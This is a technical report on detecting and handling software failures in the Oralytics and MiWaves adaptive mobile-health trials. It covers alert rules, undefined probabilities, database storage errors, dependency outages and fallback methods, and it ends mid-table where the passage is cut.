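Software represents the result of an undefined calculation, such as infinity divided by infinity, as "not a number". In standard computer arithmetic, any test of whether this value is greater or less than another value is false. R5 as published consists of two such tests, "greater than 0.8" and "less than 0.2", so code that follows its wording literally sends no alert when the result is not a number.

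A program can make its random choice by drawing a number between 0 and 1 and sending a prompt if the number is below the action probability. If the action probability is undefined, that test would always come out false, and the participant would get no prompts. The fault can also spread, because almost any calculation that includes an undefined value returns another one. In a model that pools participants' data, one undefined reward could spoil the estimates for everybody.

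If the fault affected all participants, the MiWaves group rule for missing prompts would detect it after one decision point. If it affected only one participant, the seven-day rule would take longer to detect it. MiWaves also had a yellow alert for an invalid probability passed between components, which would help if the code counted an undefined value as invalid. Ghosh and colleagues report that when the algorithm re-estimates its variances each week, the software checks that the noise variance is above zero and that the matrices have positive eigenvalues. This helps prevent the algorithm from taking the square root of a negative variance. However, the estimates of the prompt's effect change daily, so six updates a week happen without these checks.

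Reversing the test fixes R5. The check then sends an alert unless the probability is at least 0.2 and at most 0.8. An undefined value doesn't meet that condition, so it triggers an alert. Before enrolment, developers can confirm that 0.19, 0.81 and an undefined value each trigger one.

If every probability is 0.8, R5 raises no alert because 0.8 does not exceed its upper limit of 0.8. The MiWaves run flags would raise alerts about half the time, but they would do the same if the algorithm had correctly learned that prompts help everyone.

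The exact value is a better clue. The MiWaves function approaches 0.8 but never mathematically reaches it. In double-precision arithmetic, it rounds to exactly 0.8 only when the advantage exceeds about 1.8 points, more than half the engagement scale. For the action probability to be exactly 0.8, nearly the whole bell curve would have to lie above that threshold. If the database keeps all the digits, a stored value of exactly 0.8 is therefore almost as suspicious as 0.81. Rewards on the wrong scale could cause it. If the software recorded engagement from 0 to 300 when the function was designed for 0 to 3, an advantage of 0.05 would appear as 5, and ρ would rise from 0.42 to 0.8.

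Developers could add an alert for action probabilities exactly at a limit, and a less urgent one for when more than half of the active participants have probabilities within 0.01 of a limit after an update. Real learning would sometimes trigger the second alert. When it goes off, engineers would first check the scale of the rewards, which takes a few minutes.

An algorithm that has stopped updating can still return different probabilities from one decision point to the next, because participants' states change. MiWaves had eight possible states, so a frozen policy could give each participant up to eight different probabilities, and a check for a single repeated value would miss the failure. The check should compare probabilities for the same participant in the same state before and after a scheduled update. New data arrive every day from many people, so the two values should differ at least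 in their later decimals.

Both trials had yellow alerts for updates that ran and failed, but neither listed an alert for an update that never started while the rest of the service kept working. A timer would catch this by alerting engineers when the newest policy is more than 26 hours old in a trial with daily updates, or more than eight days old in a trial with weekly updates. The timer should run separately from the scheduler that starts the updates, because otherwise both could stop together.

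If every probability really is the same, the value can help identify the cause. Both trials used 0.5 as a fallback when the algorithm could not choose, so a column of exact 0.5s probably means that the software is using the fallback. Frozen probabilities do less damage than undefined ones because the software still randomizes with valid probabilities, so inverse-probability weighting still works, but participants lose the benefit of further learning.

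### Correct learning from very little data

A probability close to a limit early in a trial may come from a fault or from a few lucky results. To find out which, engineers can recalculate the probability from the saved policy and the participant's state, then rebuild the policy from the saved history, and finally compare that history with the original data. If everything matches, the algorithm worked as its designers intended, and the remaining question is how much evidence it had.

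The starting values in MiWaves made extreme probabilities unlikely early in the trial. Suppose one participant is alone in the trial for a week, with 14 decision points at probabilities near 0.5. In a simplified model with a single general benefit of prompting, her average reward would have to be about 2.5 points higher with a prompt than without one for her probability to reach 0.79, and the reward scale spans only 3 points. With a week of data from 100 participants, a difference of about 0.4 points would be enough. A probability of 0.79 would therefore suggest a fault in the lone participant's case, but later in the trial it could be the result of learning.

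An adaptive trial without such safeguards can become lopsided almost at once. The best-known case is a trial in newborns with severe breathing failure, which Robert Bartlett and colleagues at the University of Michigan published in *Pediatrics* in 1985. It tested extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. The team assigned treatments by randomized play-the-winner, which works like drawing a ball from an urn. The urn starts with one ball for each treatment. A survival adds a ball for the treatment the infant received, and a death adds a ball for the other one.

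The first infant got ECMO and survived, which made the odds two to one that the next would get ECMO. The second got conventional care and died, which raised the odds to three to one. All the later infants got ECMO and survived, so the trial ended with 11 infants on ECMO and one on conventional care, even though the method worked as designed. From the third infant on, the probability of ECMO was at least 0.75 and rose with every survival, so an unbroken run like this had about a one in four chance of happening.

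Critics objected that a comparison needed far more than one infant on conventional care. If the treatments had been equally good and one of the 12 infants was bound to die, there was a 1 in 12 chance that it would be the one on conventional care. Statisticians who tried to allow for the changing probabilities disagreed widely about the strength of the evidence. In the randomized phase of a later Boston trial, published in 1989, four of ten infants on conventional care died, while all nine on ECMO survived. In a larger British trial, reported in 1996, 54 of the 92 infants assigned to conventional care died, compared with 30 of the 93 assigned to ECMO.

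The 1985 trial had thus favoured the better treatment, but its evidence did not settle the question. An upper limit of 0.8 on the probability of ECMO would have put about two of the last ten infants on conventional care. That would have improved the comparison slightly but risked those infants' lives. The case for limits is much stronger in a trial of toothbrushing prompts, where assigning the less effective option does little harm.

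### Re-sampling the Oralytics trial

Trella and colleagues ran the simulations showing that chance could explain one apparent case of learning in Oralytics as part of a larger analysis of 16 states. Each state combined the time of day (morning or evening), whether the participant had opened the app the day before, recent brushing time (about 28 or 100 seconds), and the share of recent decision points with a prompt (20 or 45 per cent). For each state, they followed the ratio m/s through the weekly updates. A rising ratio means that the algorithm is becoming more confident that a prompt helps in that state.

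For the simulations, they fitted a model of brushing behaviour to each participant with usable data. They then altered the models to remove the benefit of a prompt in the state under study, while keeping the effects in other states as close as possible to the originals. In each rerun of the trial, participants joined on their real start dates.

In one state (evening, poor recent brushing, few recent prompts, app not opened), the real ratio rose above the simulated values, which suggests that the algorithm had learned that prompts help there. In another (morning, good recent brushing, more frequent prompts, app opened), the evidence suggested that prompts were ineffective. But the developers had expected a larger benefit for people who had opened the app, and their starting values put the ratio for that state at about 0.9.

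The analysis has two weaknesses. First, the comparison relies on plots rather than a formal test, and a few of the 16 states may differ from the simulations by chance. Second, the model replaces any negative effect of a prompt with zero, so a prompt never makes simulated participants brush worse. When the researchers set the average effect in a state to zero, the effect could still be positive on some days but never negative, which leaves a slight benefit overall. This makes the rise in the first state more convincing and the evidence of ineffectiveness in the second somewhat less convincing.

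The Oralytics simulations needed data from the finished trial, but developers could prepare a similar comparison in advance. Before MiWaves began, Ghosh and colleagues built simulated participants from an earlier study of 70 people, 42 of whom had enough data to use. They ran each candidate algorithm through 500 simulated trials in each of nine settings, which differed in the size and pattern of treatment effects. Developers could use such runs to record the usual range of action probabilities for each day of the trial. A probability far outside that range would be a reason for engineers to look for a fault, even if it lay between 0.2 and 0.8.

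## Data that are lost or saved wrongly

The checks on runs and action probabilities depend on the database, and so does the analysis after the trial. Oralytics had one alert for storage problems, rule R3, which reported an error in saving a participant's data. R3 can detect a failed write, but not a write that succeeds and stores the wrong value. Seven Oralytics participants ended up with unusable data, and it is unclear from the published record which kind of error was responsible.

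### What the database has to hold

An analyst needs eight things from each decision point. Some of them can be worked out again later if the database loses them.

| Item | Main use | If the database has lost it |
|---|---|---|
| State, as the algorithm saw it | Recomputing the action probability | Often gone for good, because later data may differ from what the algorithm had |
| Policy version, with its estimates | Recomputing the action probability | Analysts can rerun the updates on the data that each one used |
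| Action probability | Weighting the observation | Analysts can recompute it from the state, the policy and the code |
| Random seed | Repeating the draw | Gone for good |
| Action (prompt or no prompt) | Comparing prompted and unprompted decision points | Analysts can repeat the draw, or look in the controller's records |
| Raw outcome | Measuring the effect of a prompt | Gone, unless an outside system has a copy |
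| Reward | Rerunning the policy updates | Analysts can recalculate it from the raw outcome, the state and the action |
| Code version | Every recalculation above | Gone, unless a deployment log shows which version ran when |

A lost seed cannot be recovered from the action, because many seeds lead to the same action. Oralytics used whole numbers from 0 to 999 as seeds, and when the probability of sending a prompt was 0.7, about 700 of them would lead to a prompt.

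The state needs the most care because it can have two correct versions. If an Oralytics participant hadn't opened the app for a few days, her phone followed an old schedule of prompts. The algorithm had chosen those prompts before she brushed on those days, so it had used her latest known brushing average and assumed that she would not open the app. An analyst needs these assumed values to recompute the probability, but the algorithm needs the real values, which arrived later, to learn from. Oralytics kept both in separate tables.

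Ghosh and colleagues describe a deployment of HeartSteps, the physical-activity project, in which step counts sometimes arrived too late for a decision and the algorithm used estimates instead. The software did not log the estimates, and the real counts later overwrote them. This made the step data more accurate, but researchers could no longer reconstruct how the algorithm had made those decisions.

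The reward and the raw outcome also need separate fields. The main analysis of Oralytics concerns brushing, not the reward. The reward uses a brushing figure capped at 180 seconds, so sessions of 200 and 260 seconds both count as 180 and the original figures can't be recovered. Oralytics therefore saved the uncapped figure, the brushing and pressure durations used to calculate it, the penalty for excessive prompting, and the three yes-or-no conditions that determined the penalty.

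To rerun a policy update, analysts must know which records it used. Oralytics labeled each record with the number of the first policy that learned from it. MiWaves stored a list of participants, the location of a saved data file and an identifier for the code version with each policy. If that file holds the data as they stood at the update, it remains useful even if someone later corrects a record in the main tables. The Oralytics method works only if the records stay unchanged. The Oralytics tables have no field for the code version, so the team presumably saved it elsewhere.

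### How storage errors change the result

Suppose, with invented figures, that participants are in state A half the time and state B the other half. In state A, they brush for 100 seconds if they get no prompt, and the algorithm sends a prompt with probability 0.8. In state B, they brush for 60 seconds if they get no prompt, and the algorithm sends one with probability 0.2. A prompt adds 10 seconds in both states.

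If the probabilities are missing from the database, a plain comparison gives 102 seconds with a prompt (0.8 × 110 + 0.2 × 70) and 68 seconds without one (0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 60). The apparent effect is 34 seconds, but the true effect is 10 seconds, which inverse-probability weighting would recover if the probabilities had been saved.

| What the analyst has | Apparent effect in seconds |
|---|---|
| The true probabilities | 10 |
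| No probabilities, or 0.5 at every decision point | 34 |
| The probability of a prompt, misread as the probability of the choice made | 28 |
| State A's probabilities on state B's records, and the reverse | 45 |
| The true probabilities, but with half of state A's prompted records missing | 3 |

In this example, an analyst who had lost the probabilities but kept the states could still get the right answer by replacing each missing probability with the share of decision points in that state that had a prompt. Those shares would be close to 0.8 in state A and 0.2 in state B. This method would work much less well for Oralytics, where the state included two averages on continuous scales and the probabilities changed with each weekly policy. It would be better there to recompute each probability from the saved policy and state.

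The misreading in the third row is easy to make. The MiWaves database design describes the stored number as the probability of the selected action, but the formulas for its algorithm use the probability of a prompt. If a prompt had a probability of 0.8 and the algorithm didn't send one, the stored number should be 0.2 under the first definition and 0.8 under the second. Either definition is fine as long as the analyst knows which one the software used, and the data can show this. If the number is the probability of a prompt, its average should be close to the share of decision points with a prompt. In the example, that share is 0.5, while the average probability of the selected action is 0.68.

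The last row shows why a partial loss can do more harm than a total outage. If the database saves nothing for a day, the trial loses that day's prompted and unprompted records alike. But a prompted record may contain extra fields, such as the time the message was sent, and an error in one of those fields could block the prompted records while the unprompted ones are saved. Weighting by the original probabilities can't correct for that, because those probabilities describe how often the algorithm sent a prompt, not how often the database saved the result.

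### Writes that fail

An alert like R3 is easy to build. Trella and colleagues suggest using exception handling, a standard programming feature that lets a program respond to an error instead of stopping. The code tries to save the record, and if that produces an error, it sends an email with the participant's identifier. MiWaves had comparable checks with lower severity grades.

Trella and colleagues name timeouts, failed or closed connections and full storage as the usual causes, and each calls for a different response.

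A timeout means the database did not respond within the time allowed. The write may still succeed after the timeout, so retrying it can create a duplicate record. Developers can prevent this by having the database accept only one record for each combination of participant and decision point.

Database servers often close connections after a long idle period. MySQL, a widely used database program, does so after eight hours by default. A service like the one in Oralytics, which did most of its work in a single morning job, could easily lose its connection before the next day's job. Reconnecting and trying again usually solves the problem, so the software should log the first failure and send an alert only if the second attempt also fails.

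Full storage is the most damaging of the three. It blocks new records for all participants until somebody adds space. The software can often still read old data, so the algorithm could go on choosing treatments without saving its choices. With 25 active participants, each day of delay would lose the data from 50 decision points.

When an action fails, the software can fall back on a random choice, but Trella and colleagues note that there is no obvious equivalent for data that fail to save. Ghosh and colleagues recommend that phones and wearables keep their data until the upload to the cloud has succeeded. The same rule seems to offer a partial remedy for the algorithm's service, which could write each record to a local file first and delete that copy only after the database confirms the write. This would protect against timeouts and closed connections, and would also help with full storage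 if the file were on a different disk.

The order of saving and sending matters too. The Oralytics service saved its choices before passing them on, so if a save failed, the software could stop and phones would keep using earlier schedules that were already in the database. If the service had sent its choices first, participants could have received prompts that the database had no record of.

### The seven Oralytics participants

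In their account of the deployed algorithm, Trella and colleagues report that the data of 7 of the 79 participants were "incorrectly saved" because of an engineering issue. These participants account for 980 of the 11,060 planned decision points, or about 9 per cent. They do not explain what the issue was, when it began or which fields it affected. Saving errors were a red issue under R3, but the final count for Oralytics includes no red issues.

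The same paper lists 15 dated engineering problems, none of which was a failed write. They were outages of the algorithm's service, failures to read from its database, and failures to get app data from the controller. The three read failures involved one, one and five participants, but the list doesn't show whether these were seven different people, and nothing in the paper connects them with the unusable data. In each case the documented consequence was a schedule with prompt probabilities of 0.5, which would not by itself make a participant's whole record unusable.

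At least four explanations fit the published facts:

- The fault was outside the algorithm. The toothbrush's data provider, the app or the controller may have stored or labelled some of the data wrongly. In spring 2024, Trella and colleagues wrote that Oralytics had had no red issues "caused by the RL algorithm". The final count does not repeat that qualification but may have followed the same rule.
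- The software saved the wrong content without any error. R3 would not have gone off, and a count based on alerts would have missed the problem.
- The writes failed, but the alert didn't work or nobody counted it. Trella and colleagues say that Oralytics staff checked for red issues by hand, and a daily look at prompt counts would not reveal a failed write. The earlier 2024 paper, however, describes the check for saving errors as part of the code.
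- The problem arose, or came to light, after the period that the count covers. The team might have damaged the data while exporting them, for example, or discovered an old fault only when it prepared the analysis.

The trial lost data from whole participants rather than from scattered decision points, which suggests an error in something that all of a person's records share. For example, a wrong start date could attach every reward to the wrong decision point. But the team may have excluded everyone with even a few bad records, so the pattern doesn't rule out any of the four explanations.

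Excluding the seven affected participants makes the estimates about 5 per cent less precise, which is tolerable. The estimates could also be biased if the fault was not random, for example if it affected only one type of phone or one recruitment period, because the other 72 participants might then not represent the group. The team could help readers judge this by publishing the seven participants' start dates and phone types.

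The faulty records may also have affected the other participants' treatment, since Oralytics trained one model on pooled data. That would not invalidate the analysis of those participants, because their stored probabilities would still be the ones the algorithm used. But it would be a reason to keep the seven participants' records, errors included, because rerunning the policy updates without them would produce different policies from the ones used to choose the prompts.

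### Finding wrong values

The simplest check is to read each record back straight after saving it and compare it with the original. This catches rounding, missing digits and values in the wrong column, but not values that were wrong before they were saved.

Counting records reveals when the software never tried to save one, which causes no error and so no R3 alert. In Oralytics, each active participant should have gained two records a day in the table of executed choices, reaching 140 by the end. In MiWaves, each participant's total should have been 60. Too few records point to missing data, and too many point to duplicates. MiWaves had an alert for duplicate decision points and a field showing whether each record was complete. The expected number should come from the trial's enrolment list, because the algorithm's list may be missing a participant.

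A complete set of records can still contain false zeros. In the data from the 72 Oralytics participants, brushing time was zero at 48 per cent of decision points. A zero could mean that the participant didn't brush, or that she did but the recording never arrived. Ghosh and colleagues report that the toothbrush had no storage of its own, so it permanently lost some sessions when the connection failed. Because zeros are so common, a range check would not detect the false ones.

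False zeros can also create an effect that doesn't exist. In an invented example, participants brush for 70 seconds on average with or without a prompt, but a prompt makes them more likely to dock the toothbrush properly. If 95 per cent of recordings arrive after a prompt and 90 per cent without one, and the software saves missing recordings as zeros, prompts will appear to add 3.5 seconds of brushing. To avoid this, the database needs a separate code for missing data, along with the time of the last successful upload from each toothbrush.

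Comparing databases can reveal errors that a count would miss. In both trials, the backend controller and the algorithm kept separate databases. Trella and colleagues list comparing the two as a task for after a trial, but a daily comparison would find errors while the team could still fix them. The software would check that both databases had the same active participants, the same choice for each participant and the same outcome data. On the first day of MiWaves, the trial team removed some fraudulent participants from the trial but not from the algorithm's list, and as a result participants got choices meant for someone else. Comparing the two lists would have exposed the problem before the next decision point.

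MiWaves had part of such a check. The controller returned each completed decision point to the algorithm's service with a request number, and an alert went off if the algorithm's database had no action with that number. The service also checked the returned action, seed, probability and policy number, but the published error codes refer only to "invalid" values, so it may not have compared them with the stored originals. An exact comparison would detect a probability that had changed from 0.7 to 0.4, but a check for valid values would miss it because both are valid.

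Comparing databases has a limit of its own. If both databases copied a wrong value from the same source, they will agree.

Researchers can test whether the records are consistent with the algorithm by replaying stored decisions, either by rebuilding policies, recomputing probabilities or repeating draws. Ghosh and colleagues report that researchers in both Oralytics and MiWaves rebuilt the model's parameters after each update and matched them against the deployment logs.

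Repeating the draw is the weakest of these tests. If the true probability was 0.8 but the database has 0.5, the repeated draw gives a different choice only when the random number was between 0.5 and 0.8. A single replay misses the error 70 per cent of the time, though replaying ten records with this error would reveal it with a probability of 97 per cent. Recomputing the probability from the policy and state would reveal the error at the first record. The comparison needs a small tolerance because the last digits can differ between computers.

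A replay can reproduce the original policy exactly even if the inputs were wrong. For example, if the software had saved one participant's brushing under another's name before an update, the original and rebuilt policies would match because both would be computed from the same wrong data. So although the parameters matched in Oralytics, wrong content could still explain why the seven records were unusable.

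Ghosh and colleagues describe a bug of this sort in MiWaves, where the algorithm got the time of day wrong and could treat a morning as an evening. The developers fixed the bug during the trial and gave the corrected code a new version number. Replaying the affected decisions with the old code would have given the same results, because the stored state contained the wrong time of day. To detect such a fault, the software has to compare the state with something the algorithm did not produce, such as the local time on the participant's phone. Oralytics could also have checked the state against its decision-point numbers. Even-numbered decision points were always mornings, so an even number with an evening state would have been an error.

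## Failures in the systems the algorithm depends on

A failure in a dependency, such as the backend controller, can make the algorithm base its choices on bad data or stop those choices from reaching the phone. Most incidents reported in Oralytics and MiWaves were of this kind.

### What the algorithm receives

The Oralytics algorithm requested data through endpoints, which are fixed addresses where one program can call another. It received replies in JSON, a text format that stores data in named fields. These requests can fail in five ways.

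| What the algorithm receives | Example | Oralytics code | MiWaves codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No answer | The controller is down | Y1 | 316 |
| An unreadable answer | The text breaks off halfway, so the software can't convert it from JSON | Y2 | No close match |
| A malformed answer | The text is readable, but a field is missing or has an impossible value | Y3 | Many, such as 210 (cannabis use missing) and 306 (invalid probability) |
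| An empty answer | The reply is valid but contains no records | Y4 | 317 |
| A well-formed answer that is wrong | The data are a day old or belong to somebody else | None | 318, 319 and 322 catch some cases |

The software can check for the first four from the reply alone, but to detect a wrong answer it must compare the reply with other information. For example, MiWaves raises code 322 when a decision point already exists in the algorithm's database, so the new record must be a duplicate.

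Oralytics code Y7 covers a failure of the algorithm's own service rather than of a system it depends on. When the service is down, the controller gets no response and no new schedules.

MiWaves had 66 numbered codes below the red tier, in five families.

| Family | Number of codes | What they check | Main kinds of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorization (0–11) | 12 | Whether the calling program has permission | Missing, malformed or invalid credentials |
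| Registration (100–109) | 10 | A new participant's identifier, dates and notification times | Malformed values |
| Choosing an action (200–211) | 12 | The check-in data and the calculation of the choice | Malformed or missing fields, and errors inside the algorithm |
| Closing a decision point (300–324) | 25 | The record that the controller returns afterwards | Every kind except unreadable |
| Policy update (400–406) | 7 | Saving the data and re-estimating the model | Errors inside the algorithm |

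Many of these codes apply to requests the controller sent to the algorithm, and Y1 to Y4 apply to replies. The same five kinds of failure can occur in either direction.

### Failures that came with more participants

In Oralytics, the service requested participants' app data from the backend controller. As more people joined the trial, the service exceeded the permitted number of requests per minute. The controller ignored the excess, and one participant's request produced an empty reply. Trella and colleagues report that an automatic check for unreadable data detected the problem and emailed the engineers. Without the app data, the algorithm could not construct the participant's current state, and the service left the affected data out of the policy update. The engineers and the controller team solved the problem by requesting the data more efficiently. The published accounts differ on whether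 the limit belonged to the controller or to an external system.

An empty text isn't valid JSON, so the alert reported an unreadable answer, and the engineers had to trace the fault to the request limit themselves. When a web server refuses a request because a client has sent too many, it can return the standard status code 429, "too many requests". If the controller had returned that code and the alert had included it, the engineers would have known the cause from the email.

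In a second fault, the controller returned malformed data for another participant that the algorithm could not process. The effect on the policy update was the same, and the two teams corrected the data format. The trial's incident table contains no Y3 alerts, so the team apparently counted this failure under Y2 as well.

The blank schedules in Oralytics also came from a limit, in this case on how long the controller would wait for the algorithm's service. Every morning the service prepared 140 choices for each participant, or about 3,500 for 25 people. The controller stopped waiting before the service had finished and sent blank schedules to participants whose choices had not arrived. Clinical staff noticed on their dashboard that only a small fraction of participants had prompts scheduled. They contacted both software teams, as the teams had agreed before the trial. Trella and colleagues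 found that the algorithm's service was working properly. The controller team fixed the problem on the next business day, and the algorithm's developers recorded which participants and decision points it had affected.

A blank schedule is a valid file, so the app presumably replaced the old schedule with it. Sending nothing would probably have been better, because the phones would have kept their old schedules.

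Ghosh and colleagues report that in MiWaves, the algorithm and the controller shared memory on the same cloud computer, with nothing to isolate them from each other. Twice during the trial, the computer ran so low on memory that the controller malfunctioned and the algorithm crashed along with its database. One crash interrupted the daily policy update before the software had marked the new policy as complete, so after the restart the algorithm used the previous day's policy until the next update succeeded.

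The published model's design may partly explain why memory use grew. The model has 24 coefficients for each participant, and its update uses a square table with a row and a column for every coefficient of everyone who has joined. At standard precision, that table takes up about half a megabyte for ten participants and 69 megabytes for 122. A calculation with several copies of the table could need a few hundred megabytes. This wouldn't fill a large server, but the algorithm shared its computer with the controller and the databases.

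The team increased the computer's memory and added an alarm that emailed the developers when memory use passed a threshold. Trella and colleagues report that the alarm went off once later in the trial, and the team increased the memory again. The alarm probably prevented a third crash, because it alerted the developers before anything had failed. Ghosh and colleagues recommend running each component in a container, a software enclosure with its own memory allocation. A container would have prevented a memory shortage in the algorithm from crashing the controller, although the algorithm could still have crashed.

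All three problems depended on the number of participants, and the tests before the trials were small. Oralytics had a pilot with nine participants, and MiWaves had two rounds of testing with five to ten people each. Tests this small can show whether the parts work together, but they reveal little about limits that a trial reaches at 25 or 100 participants. Developers could find those limits with little effort by enrolling 200 invented participants in a test copy of the system and running it for several simulated weeks.

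### Lists and clocks that disagreed

When the MiWaves team removed fraudulent participants on the first day, the algorithm still counted them as active, and other participants got assignments meant for someone else. The developers corrected both components within a day. They added a field so the algorithm could identify active participants, then restarted the system.

The published account does not explain how the assignments moved from one person to another. One program probably matched people to choices by their position in a list. Suppose the algorithm returns choices for Ana, Ben, Carla and Dev, in that order, but the controller has removed Ben from its list. Carla then gets Ben's choice, and Dev gets Carla's. Attaching each participant's identifier to their choice prevents this, because the controller can then reject any choice whose identifier doesn't match.

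The damage was limited because the failure happened early. New participants all had a probability close to 0.46 of receiving a prompt, so another person's assignment was drawn with nearly the same probability as their own. A month later, one participant's probability might have been 0.3 and another's 0.75. If the database had then stored each participant's own probability beside someone else's assignment, the weights in the later analysis would have been wrong.

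The MiWaves trial team could have foreseen that it might need to remove participants, because it recruited through social media and screened applicants with bot tests, internet-address checks and identity checks. Yet none of the ten registration codes covers removing a participant from the list.

In the second MiWaves problem, the controller skipped its scheduled tasks for a decision point if a participant had travelled to another time zone and missed a check-in. The algorithm then received an empty or duplicate record, a failure that codes 317, 318 and 322 were designed to detect. The account does not describe how the skip happened, but a flight from Los Angeles to New York moves the phone's clock forward by three hours, possibly past the time a task was due.

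The teams decided not to fix this during the trial because it affected less than 3 per cent of decision points, or fewer than about 220 of the planned 7,320. The algorithm left those decision points out of its updates. Not fixing the problem was reasonable, but every missing record belonged to somebody who had missed a check-in, so the remaining data make participants look slightly more engaged than they were.

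A related but more serious fault occurred when the algorithm received an empty record for a participant. It could not update that participant's time of day, and every later value was affected too. This suggests that the software worked out the time of day by alternating between morning and evening. If so, one skipped decision point would have swapped the participant's mornings and evenings until another skip reversed the error.

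The teams fixed this fault within two business days by having the controller send a label for the time of day with each message. The algorithm no longer had to infer the time of day from the previous decision point, so one lost message could not affect the next. Two of the MiWaves codes, 211 and 324, report a missing or invalid "window label". Each is the last code in its family, so the developers may have added them as part of this fix.

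The stored probabilities were still the ones the algorithm had used, so inverse-probability weighting works if the analyst looks up the true time of day before comparing mornings with evenings. The error did harm learning, because the algorithm credited morning results to evenings and vice versa.

### Crashes and lost connections

Three times during the Oralytics trial, the algorithm lost the connection to its database while choosing treatments, so it could not read the participants' states. As a result, seven participants received non-personalized schedules. The software notified the engineers, who restarted the database each time and monitored it for the following week. Trella and colleagues wrote after the trial that they were still investigating the cause, but they never published one.

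The three failures affected one, one and five participants, when about 25 were usually active. A database outage lasting all morning would have affected everyone, so the connection more likely dropped partway through the morning job and then came back, as it might after a timeout or a brief overload.

Restarting the database restores the service but may destroy evidence of why it failed. Information about open connections, current memory use and the slowest queries is usually available only while the database is running. A script that saves this information before each restart would take a few seconds to run, and it would have let the engineers compare the first two failures.

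The whole Oralytics service also sometimes crashed. It created no new schedules on those days, so phones used the ones they already had. The engineers restarted the service, and it was available again the next day.

A crashed program can't send an email about its own crash, so an alert like Y7 has to come from a program that is still running, preferably on another machine. The published descriptions don't say which program sent the alert. The controller may have provided the evidence, since the developers planned to document the times of its failed calls to the algorithm. A separate timer, like the one for missed policy updates, could also cover the morning job by alerting the engineers if the service hasn't reported finishing it by a set time.

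### Conflicting incident counts

The written descriptions of the incidents and the published tables give different totals.

| Incident | Written description | Tables |
|---|---|---|
| Oralytics: app data missing or unreadable | 2 occasions, 2 participants | 8 occurrences, 8 participants |
| Oralytics: database connection lost | 3 occasions | 3 occurrences, 7 participants |
| Oralytics: service crashed | 2 occasions | 4 occurrences, 94 participants |
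| MiWaves: algorithm unable to choose | 3 issues | 2 occurrences, 37 participants |

The Oralytics tables add up to 15 occurrences, but the written descriptions add up to seven. The trial's dated list of engineering problems also has 15 entries, so the tables are probably complete. The written descriptions may group repeated failures with the same cause, or they may have been written before the team finished counting.

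The 94 participants affected by crashes must include repeats, since the trial enrolled only 79 people. The four crashes affected an average of 23.5 participants each in a trial with about 25 active participants, which suggests that each crash affected nearly everyone active at the time. If each of the 15 occurrences lasted one day, they affected 109 of the trial's 5,530 participant-days, or about 2 per cent. That total excludes the blank schedules, for which no count of affected participants is available.

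The MiWaves figures are harder to reconcile. The summary table lists one yellow issue for the whole trial, the mismatch in active participants, but the description also includes the skipped data and the wrong time of day. The table of failed choices lists two more occurrences. The team may have counted only new types of problem in one place and individual events in another. Developers of other trials therefore can't use these totals to estimate how often such failures will happen. They would learn more from a dated log with one line per event.

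### Few broad checks or many specific ones

Oralytics had seven yellow codes and MiWaves had 66. Trella and colleagues give two reasons for the difference. The Oralytics developers had less time, so they wrote broad checks that each covered many causes. They also had less control over their data, whereas the MiWaves developers could check individual steps. For example, Oralytics had one check for failed communication with the controller, while MiWaves had separate checks for a missing, malformed or invalid authorization token (the string of characters a program presents to prove it has permission).

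The explanation about control is convincing, but the one about time needs a qualification because MiWaves had less development time overall. An experienced developer and a junior engineer spent about a year on the Oralytics software, including less than two months on the monitoring system. One experienced researcher designed the whole MiWaves system, including monitoring, in three weeks and built it in three months. MiWaves may have benefited because the same person planned the checks and the code together, since adding a check to a function is easiest while writing the function.

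Specific codes make diagnosis faster. All eight Oralytics app-data alerts had the code Y2, although they had at least two causes that needed different repairs. In MiWaves, separate codes for empty and duplicate records could direct the developers to the step where the controller closed a decision point.

The 66 MiWaves codes did not cover the trial's worst incidents. There was no code for low memory, a removed participant or a reversed time of day. Twelve codes were for authorization, but neither trial reported an authorization failure. Developers can write specific checks only for failures they have thought of. The MiWaves developers evidently knew this, because they included six codes for an "unknown error", which are as broad as any check in Oralytics.

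Many codes can also mean many emails. If MiWaves emailed the developers about every skipped decision point, they could have received up to 220 emails about a fault they had already decided to leave alone. Combining repeats into a daily total would avoid this and still show a sudden rise.

A team with little time is probably better off with a few broad checks that record a lot of detail. The Oralytics alerts already named the endpoint and the participant. If they had also included the status code, the first part of the raw reply, the waiting time and the number of requests in the past minute, the team could have distinguished the request limit from the malformed data without a new code for either. After that, specific checks are worth adding where two causes need different people to fix them, or where a failure would otherwise look like success.

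### Failures that no error code can catch

An error code appears only if some component detects that its own step has failed. When the blank schedules went out, the algorithm's service had built correct schedules, the controller had sent valid files, and the app could load them. The controller had reached its waiting limit, but it treated the missing schedules as blank ones and carried on. The misdirected MiWaves assignments were also valid choices for real people, and "evening" is a valid entry for time of day even when it is recorded at eight in the morning.

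To find such failures, the software has to check the final result against what should be there. This is easy for blank schedules, because the Oralytics algorithm should almost never produce one. Its policy gave a prompt a probability of at least 0.2 at each of the first 28 choices in a schedule, and the probability was fixed at 0.5 for the other 112, so the chance of a schedule with no prompts is less than 1 in 10³⁶. The controller could have blocked every blank schedule without depriving any participant of a legitimate one.

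Late data are harder to recognize. Ghosh and colleagues report that toothbrush recordings arrived late when participants docked the brush badly or had Bluetooth or Wi-Fi problems. Until a recording arrives, a request for recent brushing data succeeds but returns no sessions, which creates the same false zeros as a lost recording.

If ten typical participants all have zeros for a whole day, the data feed has almost certainly failed. Zeros occur at 48 per cent of decision points, but if participants brush or skip independently, the chance of zeros for all 20 of their sessions in a day is less than one in a million. The same test is much less useful for a fault that affects one or two people, because some participants do stop brushing for days.

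Staff could also keep a test phone in the trial, assigned to a made-up participant whose prompts they know in advance. If an expected prompt doesn't appear, something between the algorithm and the screen has failed, even if every component reports success. One phone isn't enough, though, because a failure may affect only some participants. The Oralytics controller delivered some schedules before it timed out, and the test phone's might have been among them. A daily count of phones with at least one scheduled prompt, compared with the number of active participants, would have revealed the blank schedules on the first morning.

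## What the system does when the algorithm fails

When the algorithm can't choose a treatment or update its policy, the next decision point still arrives, often before anybody has read the alert. A fallback method specifies in advance what the software will do, and Trella and colleagues describe one kind for each failure. If the algorithm can't choose a treatment, the software assigns one at random with a probability fixed before the trial. If an update fails or its data are corrupt, the software leaves the bad data out and, if necessary, keeps the previous policy until the next update.

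Without such methods, someone would have to improvise when the algorithm failed. Trella and colleagues argue that improvised changes to the algorithm would make the trial harder to replicate. Ghosh and colleagues add that people often leave such decisions undocumented, so analysts can't reconstruct why participants got the treatments they did.

### The Oralytics backup schedule

Each morning, the Oralytics service chose every participant's treatments for the next 70 days, and the phone stored the whole schedule when the participant opened the app. The algorithm had less information for choosing treatments further ahead.

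| Part of the schedule | State | Action probability |
|---|---|---|
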